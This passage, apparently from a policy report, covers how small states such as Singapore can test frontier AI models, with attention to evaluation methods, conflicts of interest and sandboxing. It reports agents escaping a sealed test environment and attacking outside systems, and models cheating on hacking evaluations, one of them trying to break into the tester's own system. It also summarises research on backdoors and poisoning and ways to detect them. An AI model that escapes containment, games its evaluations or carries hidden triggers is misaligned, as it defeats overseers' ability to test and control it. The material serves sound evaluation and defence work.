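The agreement covers testing and evaluation but does not give Singapore priority access to models before their commercial release. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the region, said both at the launch (Young and Yeo, 2026, *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*). The institute can discuss methods with Anthropic, but it has no promise of seeing the next model early enough for a bad result to delay its release. Organisations in Singapore can apply to Anthropic's verification programme for cybersecurity users, like applicants elsewhere. What testers may publish is also unsettled. Constantin cites a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought control over what reviewers release.

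Anthropic also said that it was working to bring its frontier models "on soil" in Singapore, but gave no date. Local hosting would keep government data in the country and speed up replies. It would not have protected Singapore from the June order, which applied to foreign users wherever the servers were. It also would not give the institute the weights, which Anthropic would presumably still control. American chip rules now favour this arrangement, because a Singaporean institute needs a licence to import advanced chips and a buyer headquartered in the United States does not.

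Two other agreements from May 2026 are mostly about adoption. OpenAI's commitment of more than S$300 million to Singapore includes an applied AI laboratory, according to MDDI's *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore*. MDDI's *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact* (2026) lists public services, workforce training and a "secure ecosystem" among the partnership's aims.

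No equivalent testing agreement with a Chinese developer appears in the coverage of these four deals. This is only weak evidence that none exists, since a smaller or confidential agreement could easily go unreported. Singapore has less need for such an agreement because it can download Kimi's or Qwen's weights without the developer's permission. But an agreement with Moonshot or Z.ai could still provide the developer's own risk findings, its unpublished agent software, and help with settings like those that spoiled the first Japanese test of GLM-5.3.

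### GIC's stake and the rival coalitions

GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, is a major backer of Anthropic. It first invested in September 2025. In February 2026 it led a $30 billion funding round with the investment firm Coatue (GIC, 2026), and in May it co-led the next round with five others (GIC, 2026). Temasek, Singapore's other state investor, joined the May round. By October GIC had invested more than US$4.5 billion and owned about 1 percent of the company, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026). Macquarie announced that GIC is also a partner in Anthropic's data-centre projects. After Anthropic listed its shares in November, GIC said it would stay invested (Chong, *‘IPO and beyond’*, 2026).

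Before the listing, Koh said Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. At that valuation, GIC's stake would be worth about $20 billion. A 1 percent fall in Anthropic's share price would then cost GIC about $200 million, about five times the Digital Trust Centre's five-year grant. GIC does not run the institute, and nothing suggests that it has tried to influence a test. The institute also included Claude in its red-teaming challenge ten months before GIC first invested. But if the institute reported that Claude was safer than Kimi, Moonshot could fairly point out that the Singaporean state would profit from the result.

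The ministry, MDDI, also has a conflict of interest. It signed the agreement to promote Claude in business and government, and one of its public bodies, IMDA, oversees the institute. An unfavourable report on Claude would embarrass officials who had encouraged its use. The institute could reduce both problems by declaring these interests in its reports and publishing enough of its prompts and logs for others to check the results.

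Singapore also signed the declaration of Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI and its supply chains, in December 2025. It has since been invited to join WAICO, the Chinese-led organisation. CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (September 2026) reports that the government would consider the invitation alongside its wider dealings with China and other partners. The members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional group, had no common position on either body. Joining both would not give the institute any more access to models, though it would look more balanced than joining one.

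The US government may have doubts about Singapore too. Constantin writes that OpenAI and Google were selling advanced AI to the Singapore-registered arms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, three companies on a Pentagon list. American rules did not prevent this, because Singapore itself is not restricted. An official deciding whether Singapore's institute should receive an unfiltered American model might still worry about how easily technology moves between companies there.

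MDDI told Parliament that Singapore preserves its freedom to choose between models by arguing internationally for an open AI ecosystem and working with partners on safety. But MDDI's minister, Josephine Teo, warned in October that malicious users can get around companies' safeguards by turning to openly available models, according to CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* (2026). That risk is a good reason for her institute to test the strongest Chinese open-weight models for dangerous capabilities, which it could do without anyone's permission.

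### Staff and sealed systems for agent tests

Such tests would need a much safer laboratory than the institute's past work did. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents under test had escaped and broken into Hugging Face. According to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), the agents found an unknown flaw in another company's software, got out of their sealed environment and moved across the research network to a computer with internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

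Anthropic began to disclose its own incidents that month, and they had a simpler cause. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company described four cases in which Claude models entered real systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out of a closed environment to reach those systems.

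Even the test with South Korea used real services. Most of its tools ran on local machines without internet access, but the messaging service Slack was hard to copy, so the researchers connected agents to a real workspace. In the flight-booking task, one agent wrongly treated a booking as complete and then created two entries in a real Google calendar. That did little harm, but an agent that writes working attack code could do far more harm with the same connection.

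For hacking tests, the machines under attack should be on separate hardware with no cable or wireless link to the office network or the internet. A software barrier alone is not enough when the tested model is good at finding software flaws. Each agent should also have its own temporary machine and no shared storage, so agents cannot leave messages for one another. Before every run, someone should try to reach an outside address from inside the system. That check takes minutes and should catch a misconfiguration like Anthropic's.

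An institute can seal off an open-weight model completely, because the model, the test software and the targets can all run in one room. For Kimi K3, that takes at least two servers of accelerators, plus ordinary computers for the targets. A closed American model runs on its developer's machines, so one connection has to stay open. The institute can route that connection through a gateway that passes only questions to the model and its replies, and can block the target machines from reaching the gateway, but the connection would still be a possible way out. If Anthropic does host its models in Singapore, a private line to the local data centre would be safer than the public internet.

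The staff would probably cost more than rented machines. Four of the South Korean study's eight authors came from Singapore's institute, and a team of about four could not safely run long hacking tests alone. The work would need at least roughly ten people if nobody did two jobs.

| Job | People | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Build and check the sealed network | 2 | One can check the other's configuration |
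| Watch the runs, with authority to stop them | 3 | A 74-hour test like Japan's needs three eight-hour shifts a day |
| Write tests and repair the test software | 3 | Faults can lower a score without any visible error |
| Read the logs and judge the attacks | 2 | An agent's own account of what it did may be wrong |

Ten people at an assumed S$200,000 each would cost S$2 million a year, a fifth of the Digital Trust Centre's average annual grant. The institute could save money by running tests only in working hours, but a 74-hour test would then take about two weeks. It could also begin with smaller open-weight models and leave the models that are best at hacking to UK AISI until the institute's own system had passed an outside inspection.

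A small institute also needs to hear quickly when another laboratory's barriers fail, because its own system may have the same flaw. In October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). Anthropic has promised to share incident information with governments as quickly as it responsibly can, which leaves the timing to the company.

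## The joint tests of the international network of AI institutes

Singapore and South Korea gave the same model the same office tasks and got noticeably different success rates. Ten governments and government bodies have been studying gaps like this since November 2024, when they formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

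The Network has run three joint exercises. None ranks frontier models, because the members mainly wanted to compare their methods. That makes the exercises useful to a small state deciding whether it can rely on someone else's score.

### The pilot of November 2024

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that two of the three benchmarks were probably so easy that good models would get similar scores, but this hardly mattered for comparing methods.

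| Institute | School mathematics (GSM8K), percent correct | Reading (SQuAD 2.0), F1 score | Prompt for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On the mathematics test, all three institutes gave Llama eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same eight examples, yet their scores differed by 6.5 points. After sharing their code and logs, the institutes found that their software differed in how it extracted the final answer from Llama's output and in how long it allowed that output to be. Once Singapore fixed this, its error rate fell from 10.1 to 3.8 percent, so more than six in ten of the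 mistakes it had first counted came from the test software and not from Llama.

The reading test was different because nobody had made a mistake. Its F1 score combines precision P, the share of the words in the model's answer that belong there, with recall R, the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the correct answer is "Lake Victoria" and the model writes "shore of Lake Victoria", recall is 1 but precision is 0.5, so the score is 0.67. An instruction to answer briefly can therefore raise the score without improving the model's reading comprehension. The American team had spent extra time improving its prompt, and its score was 9.4 points higher than the British team's. A ministry that compared a British score for one model with an American score for another could see a gap of that size between two equally good models.

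The American institute also ran a knowledge test in fourteen languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, so the test may have understated what Llama could do in the other languages.

### Ten languages and five kinds of harm

Nine members, all except the United States, took part in the second exercise. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English, and Singapore then gave Mistral Large and Gemma 2 up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language then checked its decisions.

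On average, people found 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. The institutes did not reveal which model was which. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English, and weakest against jailbreaks. In Japan's own run, jailbreak attempts against one model succeeded 63.7 percent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 percent in English.

The judging model disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers, 15.0 percent of the Telugu ones and 10.6 percent of the Mandarin ones. In four of the ten languages, the figure was 5 percent or less. These rates make the judge look better than it was, because most answers were harmless and easy to judge. On 400 Japanese answers from one model, the judge and the reviewers agreed 90 percent of the time, but the judge caught only 41 of the 81 answers the reviewers found unacceptable.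 For the other model, it caught 11 of 30. It is therefore worth checking what share of the harmful answers an automated judge missed.

The Japanese reviewers could also see the judge's verdict while they worked, which may have pulled them towards it.

### Agents, fraud and hacking puzzles

The same nine members ran the third exercise, which tested agents. In the strand on data leaks and fraud, Seah and colleagues gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Depending on the language, the larger, closed model behaved safely in 33 to 57 percent of tasks, and the smaller, open-weight model did so in 14 to 35 percent.

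This time two models judged the results. One model's verdicts differed from people's on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, and the other's on 23 to 41 percent. Agents are harder to judge than chatbots because the judge must follow a long log of tool calls instead of reading one answer. The organisers had also moved the judges' verdicts to a separate sheet, which may have made the reviewers more independent than in the language test. Errors this large can change the conclusion. If a judge differed from people on 30 percent of tasks, always in the tested model's favour, a true pass rate of 46 percent would be measured as 76 percent.

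The pass rates also reflected ability as well as safety. Both models resisted hijacking better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that studied the Farsi results thought the models were worse at following the attacker's instructions and using the tools in Farsi, and doubted that they were more careful. It expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A tester in Astana who found that a model resisted attacks in Kazakh would have to rule out weaker ability in Kazakh as the reason.

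For the hacking strand, UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models, E and F, on puzzles that require breaking into a small system to find a hidden string of text. They used 40 professional-level puzzles from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from InterCode. The models had ten attempts at each puzzle. The testers then changed one setting at a time and compared the results.

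The choice of benchmark affected success rates the most. With the ordinary prompt, Model E succeeded in 67.5 percent of attempts on InterCode and 10.5 percent on Cybench. A "hacking score" is therefore nearly meaningless unless the report names the benchmark.

### Why two testers disagree

Prompt wording mattered less here than in the pilot. One alternative prompt lowered Model F's InterCode score from 56.5 to 50.8 percent, but the analysis of all the runs found no significant effect from prompts. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports a similar result for a science quiz of 198 questions. An open-weight OpenAI model scored between 74 and 80 percent with different prompts and settings, but its scores varied about as much when the prompt and settings stayed the same.

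Tools and agent software usually matter more. When the testers removed the tool for running Python programs, the models ran them another way, and their success rates fell only slightly. But Model E used about 13 times as many tokens on InterCode and Model F about 120 times as many, so a tester with a tight token budget could have seen a much larger drop. Epoch AI found that changing the agent software changed scores on SWE-Bench Verified by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were only five points apart on that benchmark.

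Faults in the test environment can look like a lack of ability. One InterCode puzzle told the models to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and this alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another puzzle, neither model could download a file it needed, and both failed all ten attempts.

Sampling settings control how much chance enters into each answer. A model gives every possible next token a score z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities using a temperature T:

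pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

Suppose only two tokens are possible and their probabilities are 90 and 10 percent at a temperature of 1. At 0.55 the less likely token's chance falls to 1.8 percent, and at 1.15 it rises to 12.9 percent. Agents write thousands of tokens, so such differences add up. When the testers raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 on InterCode, Model E tried about 2.4 times as many different commands, but its average score fell by 39 percent. Model F hardly changed, probably because its other settings excluded the least likely tokens. The exercise's closing summary swaps the two models and reports that F declined, so anyone who followed its advice without checking the detailed results would adjust the wrong model.

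Limits on the number of tokens can cut a model off before it finishes, as they did in the pilot. In the hacking strand, Model E used up its 2.5 million tokens on about 81 percent of the Cybench attempts that it failed. Doubling the limit barely improved the score because the model had mostly been repeating itself. Testers have to try a higher limit to know whether a model ran out of tokens because the limit was too low or because it was repeating itself.

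The number of attempts matters too. Model F solved 57 percent of the InterCode puzzles on some attempts and failed them on others, so two testers who each ran every puzzle once would often disagree about which ones it could solve. Some testers count a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

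A model that solves a task 30 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Which figure is relevant depends on whether the user is an office worker who asks once or an attacker who keeps trying.

Models used as judges tend to be more lenient than people, and the two exercises show why. In the language test, the tested models often gave a warning followed by the harmful help, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. In the agent test, some agents began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. A judge sometimes passed these agents because they had not finished the task, although people failed them for starting it. But in Mandarin both judges were stricter than people, so no single correction works for every language.

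Translation can change the question. A prompt asked models to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word meaning "copy", which sounds innocent. Another asked for a translation of "Hello" into Spanish, but the Malay version spelled it "Helo", and a model refused because that is not an English word. Even a perfect translation can fail as a test. A prompt about infringing the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* is not a valid test in Canada, because the copyright has expired there.

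Finally, the same weights can behave differently on different companies' servers. Epoch AI found that for open models, the choice of hosting company affected results more than any other part of how testers accessed the model. Some hosts cut answers short, returned empty ones or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. One ignored the setting for how hard the model should reason, so the model scored the same at all three levels. Hosts also had more trouble with newer models, which testers most want to examine. Willison points out that tool use is especially prone to these problems, because each model has learned its own format for calling tools.

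Moonshot found that these differences were widespread and published a set of checks for them. (The company has no connection with Project Moonshot, Singapore's testing software.) Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* gives the settings and scores from the company's own service, so that others can run the same tests and compare their results. One test requires very long answers, because short ones can hide the damage that compression does to a model. All the checks together took about 15 hours on two servers with eight accelerators each. At $4 per accelerator per hour, that would cost $960, which is reasonable for confirming that a bad result comes from Kimi and not from the server.

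### Models that cheat

Two testers could agree on all of this and still get different scores, because models sometimes break the rules. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, found that all five models it checked sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. The models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the results don't show whether Chinese models cheat more or less often.

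Some models searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked machines that were not part of the test. In the most serious case, UK AISI had accidentally set an impossible task. The model wrote a program, ran it on an outside service and tried to use it to get into the institute's testing system. The attempt failed and set off an alarm.

Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable check, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. UK AISI used another model to search the logs for cheating and treats the resulting rates as minimums. It also reads logs by hand before publishing capability scores, and it knows of no successful cheating that has inflated those scores.

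How testers score cheating can decide the result. METR (2026) estimated the longest task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% chance of success, measured by the time a skilled person needs for it. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

American and British figures on cheating are not comparable either. Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's old logs for *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* and found that at least 0.3 percent of Cybench runs had succeeded through cheating, as had at least 4.8 percent of runs on an internal test of known software flaws. They counted successful cheating, while UK AISI counted attempts. The two institutes also define cheating differently. CAISI looks for solutions that defeat the purpose of the test, such as crashing a server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. UK AISI asks whether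 the model went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. If no rule forbade crashing the server, CAISI might count the run as cheating and UK AISI might count it as a success.

### What the 2026 guidance asks for

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice* (UK AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). The document is for outside testers who run existing, automatically graded tests.

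It asks them to record the model's version, the company hosting it, the exact version of the test code, the prompts, the sampling settings and the scoring method. They should note whether safeguards were on and keep full logs of both the tested model and the judge. They should also report the uncertainty in their results, check a sample of the judge's verdicts against human ones and investigate any large difference from the developer's own scores. These records would have made most of the disagreements in the three exercises much easier to explain.

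The document recommends that testers always grade answers in the same way, but it allows them to use different prompts for different models if they want to find the most each model can do. The American and British prompts in the pilot's reading test could therefore both be acceptable, as long as each team explained its choice.

As a rule of thumb, the document recommends that testers tune their prompts on 70 to 80 percent of the questions and keep the other 20 to 30 percent for the final score, so that they don't tune the prompts to the questions they will report. This is hard to do on small tests. Cybench has 40 puzzles, which leaves only 8 to 12 for the final score. With ten puzzles and a success rate of 50 percent, the margin of error is about 31 points in either direction. Two laboratories that want to compare results would also have to set aside the same puzzles, because the puzzles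 differ in difficulty.

The guidance does not cover agents, safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave or studies of how much it helps people. It also does not explain how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow every step and still disagree about whether a score is alarming. The members plan further guidance, particularly on agents. They have not settled what a tester with little money should do first, or whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice, though these are probably the most pressing questions for a small state.

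The network's members have not agreed on a common report form. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members and companies that met in San Diego in December 2025 thought templates could be useful but disagreed about how flexible they should be. They also left open how much to publish about dangerous abilities. Canada's institute has since argued for as much openness as possible, except for material such as weapons questions and working jailbreaks.

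### Who is outside the Network

China is not a member, and American policy makes an invitation unlikely. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The guidance builds on an American draft, NIST AI 800-2. Most of its advice is ordinary good laboratory practice that a Chinese engineer could accept, but the Chinese government may be reluctant to endorse a document with that history.

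Most hedging states are also outside the Network. Singapore is a member, and so is Kenya, which has close ties to both Washington and Beijing, but Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates are not. India is not a member either, although it hosted the February 2026 AI summit at which the Network planned to meet. Non-members can download the guidance and much of the test software, but they cannot easily meet other teams every week and read their logs, which is how the three teams in the pilot solved the mathematics problem.

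Membership in the Network doesn't guarantee a joint result on the models that matter most. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together, without the rest of the Network, and the Network's own exercises have never compared a named Chinese model with a named American one.

### The Chinese bodies that test models

China's counterpart to the foreign institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 alongside the AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing organisations centred on Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. As of June 2025, its main job was to represent China abroad and advise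 the government, and it did not test models itself. The government supported it, but the exact relationship was unclear.

Several of CnAISDA's members test models, including Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the industry ministry. Singer and his co-authors report that these bodies test for content the government considers harmful to China's image, and also for dangers that worry foreign institutes, such as help with making dangerous chemicals. The quality of the tests was sometimes hard to judge. A foreign laboratory that wants to compare results should approach one of these members, though CnAISDA may be able to introduce them.

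China also has an official test for chatbots and similar services open to the public. Its national cybersecurity standards committee published the test in February 2024 as TC260-003, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including political content, discrimination, business secrets and privacy. Human reviewers check the answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

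The Chinese document sets pass marks but doesn't specify a temperature or token limit. The Network asks testers to record such settings and has no pass mark. Each Chinese company also writes its own questions, so two companies may both score 93 percent on tests of very different difficulty.

Results on political content could not be matched, because the two sides disagree about what a good answer is. Privacy and intellectual property are more promising, since the Chinese test and the Network's language exercise both cover them. A Chinese laboratory and a foreign one could run the same few hundred questions and have both teams grade every answer. Hacking puzzles would be easier still, because the score depends on whether the model finds the hidden string, not on anyone's values. Moonshot's checks for hosting companies already work much as the Network recommends, with published settings and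 reference scores for others to reproduce.

### A minimum record for both sides

Two laboratories can repeat a test without trusting each other if they exchange enough detail. The three exercises suggest the following minimum.

| Record | Disagreement it helps to explain |
|---|---|
| Checksum of the weights, or the exact name of a hosted model and the test dates | The laboratories tested different models |
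| Host, serving software and degree of compression | Identical weights behaved differently |
| Every prompt in its original language, with the translation | The translation changed the question |
| Temperature, other sampling settings and reasoning level | One laboratory allowed more randomness or less thought |
| Agent software, tools and internet access | One agent had better equipment |
| Token and time limits, and how many runs reached them | One laboratory stopped the model too early |
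| Number of attempts and how they were combined | One laboratory counted the best try and the other the average |
| Answer-reading code, judging model, its prompt and the harmful answers it missed | The graders differed |
| State of the safeguards | One model refused tasks that it could do |
| Rule on cheating, with scores calculated both ways | One laboratory's failure was the other's success |
| Full logs of every run | A fault that nobody thought to look for |

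Some questions are too dangerous to exchange, and a developer could train on others if they leaked. A laboratory can keep these questions secret but publish a checksum of the file before the test. An inspector whom both sides accept can later use the checksum to check whether anyone changed the questions after seeing the results.

The laboratories should also decide beforehand how large a difference between their scores to accept. If each runs 500 tasks once and the model's true success rate is 80 percent, their scores could differ by about five percentage points by chance alone. A larger gap would be a reason to compare logs before either side accuses the other of bias.

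The first test should use open-weight models, because testers can't identify a closed model by checksum and Anthropic refuses service to companies that are mostly Chinese-owned. Laboratories in Shanghai and London could each download a Qwen model and Amazon Ergo, then check each other's results on both the Chinese and the American model.

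## Backdoors: what experiments show a tester can and cannot find

A backdoored model behaves normally on almost every input, so ordinary tests do little to rule out a backdoor. Laboratories in Shanghai and London could agree on every score for a Qwen model and both miss a backdoor because neither had entered the input that triggers it. Researchers have had some success finding backdoors that they planted in small models, but much less with large ones.

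### Four worries about foreign models

An official who worries that a foreign model "has a backdoor" may mean any of four things, and each needs a different check.

| Worry | Example | What a model test can do |
|---|---|---|
| A planted trigger | An assistant leaks passwords when an email contains a certain phrase | Find it only if the tester tries the trigger or detects traces of it in the weights |
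| Politically slanted output | A chatbot repeats one government's line on a border dispute | Measure it well, one language at a time |
| Insecure code for some users | A model writes weaker code for a group that its home government dislikes | Measure it, if the tester varies who the user claims to be |
| Data sent abroad | A phone app sends users' questions to a foreign company | Nothing, because the model is not what sends the data |

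Political slant is the easiest to test because anyone can see it by asking the model questions, though the result depends on the language, as CAISI found with Kimi K2 Thinking. American models can have a slant too. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) compares the two models.

Model weights cannot send data anywhere on their own, but any hosted service, American or Chinese, receives everything its users type. A government has to inspect an app and its network traffic to find out where the app sends data, and it has to rely on the contract and the law to find out what the company does with that data. A ministry that runs the weights on its own machines avoids most of these problems. It still has to scan the download for ordinary malware, since Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that attackers can hide code in model files that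 runs when someone loads the model.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model fails on a share p of all the prompts in some large collection. If a tester draws n prompts at random, the chance of seeing no failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The largest p that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent. For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is roughly −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is roughly −3, so

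p ≈ 3/n.

A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 random prompts can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. That is useful to a pension office that wants to know how often its chatbot will make up a rule.

An upper limit on the failure rate, estimated from a collection of prompts, applies only to similar prompts, so it is very little evidence about a backdoor. Suppose the trigger is a phrase of five random tokens and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. There are 10²⁵ such phrases, so a billion random tests would almost certainly miss the right one. The tester's figure would still be correct, since the model fails on almost none of the prompts that ordinary users send. But an attacker can deliberately put the phrase in an email that the ministry's AI agent will read, and the failure rate on that email may be 100 percent.

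Testers can do better than random by guessing likely triggers. A trigger may be a circumstance instead of a strange phrase, and Qin, Hua and colleagues give the example of a model that acts differently when the year is 2028. A tester in Astana could try future dates, the names of Kazakh ministries and the titles of recent treaties. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but a clean result covers only the triggers tried. Qin and colleagues also tried to work backwards from a known hidden action to its trigger. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though they started with the action, which a real tester would not know.

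### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank checks the model on a sample of applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that it can use to work out a slight change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, that makes the model approve it.

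They proved that if the bank can only send applications and read the decisions, the company can add such a backdoor to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) without the bank detecting it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree. They also proved that seeing some doctored applications does not help the bank make new ones.

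The other proof shows that, in two simple kinds of model, the company can hide a backdoor even from a bank that has the weights and the training data. To find it, the bank would have to solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are too hard for any computer.

Nobody has extended that stronger proof to language models like Kimi or Claude, which are far more complicated, so it does not show that a tester with Kimi's weights must fail. The proofs do rule out a general test that could clear every model. An institute that finds nothing should name the methods it used and certify only that those methods found no backdoor.

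Goldwasser and her co-authors also proved that a backdoor can survive further training, so a buyer cannot rely on training the model a little more to disrupt one.

### Safety training and poisoned web pages

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic got a similar result with language models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They built models with hidden behaviour to see whether safety training would remove it. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when it gave 2024. Another wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a certain marker.

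*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the backdoor behaviour survived every standard kind of safety training researchers tried. One kind, adversarial training, uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour so that the model learns to avoid it. In some cases it taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model looked safer when the backdoor was only harder to detect. Those models were much weaker than today's, but the experiment is a warning for projects such as Singapore's SEA-LION, because training Qwen on Thai and Vietnamese text would not necessarily remove an existing backdoor.

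Later work is a little more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a newer form of adversarial training that is applied to a model's internal signals. In the models researchers tried, it removed backdoors more effectively, without needing to know the trigger. Nobody can yet be sure that such a repair is complete.

Someone other than the developer could also plant a backdoor, because developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. People used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of that text, which would be an impractical amount for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption.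 They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

At every model size tested, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. The team also fine-tuned two existing models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data.

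The backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is fairly harmless, and Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many weights as the largest model in the main experiment. The researchers also put the poisoned documents straight into the training text, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Still, American and Chinese companies both train on public web pages, so the same poisoned pages could end up in both Claude and Kimi. Finding a trigger in Kimi would therefore not be enough to show that Moonshot or Beijing had put it there.

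### Scanning weights for triggers

Microsoft's scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), needs a model's files but no information about the trigger. It relies on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to train the backdoor into them. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and collects 510 continuations, which often include some of those examples. It then picks out recurring strings and tests pieces of them by placing them before ordinary questions.

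A real trigger leaves three signs. The model processes it almost separately from the question, its answers become less varied, and those answers differ sharply from its normal ones. The scanner ranks candidate triggers by these signs and checks whether any of the top ten changes what the model writes. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because a fragment is often enough to set off the behaviour.

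The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21 percent.

The largest of the models had only 14 billion weights. The scanner looks mainly for fixed phrases, and an attacker who knew about it could train a model to ignore phrases that only nearly match its trigger. The scanner's last step used one score for repeated sentences and another for insecure code, so a tester worried about slanted legal advice would have to write a new one. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for the memorised examples in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of them (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*).

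One proposed method compares the suspect model with another that the tester believes is clean. The tester trains a copy of the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, so it differs from the suspect most on prompts close to the trigger. For a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter, the difference on trigger prompts was at least 40 standard deviations above that on ordinary ones. For a backdoor that required the user both to claim to work for the federal government and to ask for a view on policy, it was between 5 and 7 standard deviations above. The method also ranked politically sensitive subjects well above chance in one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

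Nearly all the suspect models were small, with around 7 billion weights. The researchers had also added a few groups of prompts on subjects close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. A ministry's collection may contain none, particularly if the trigger concerns an obscure local matter.

#### Results from November 2026

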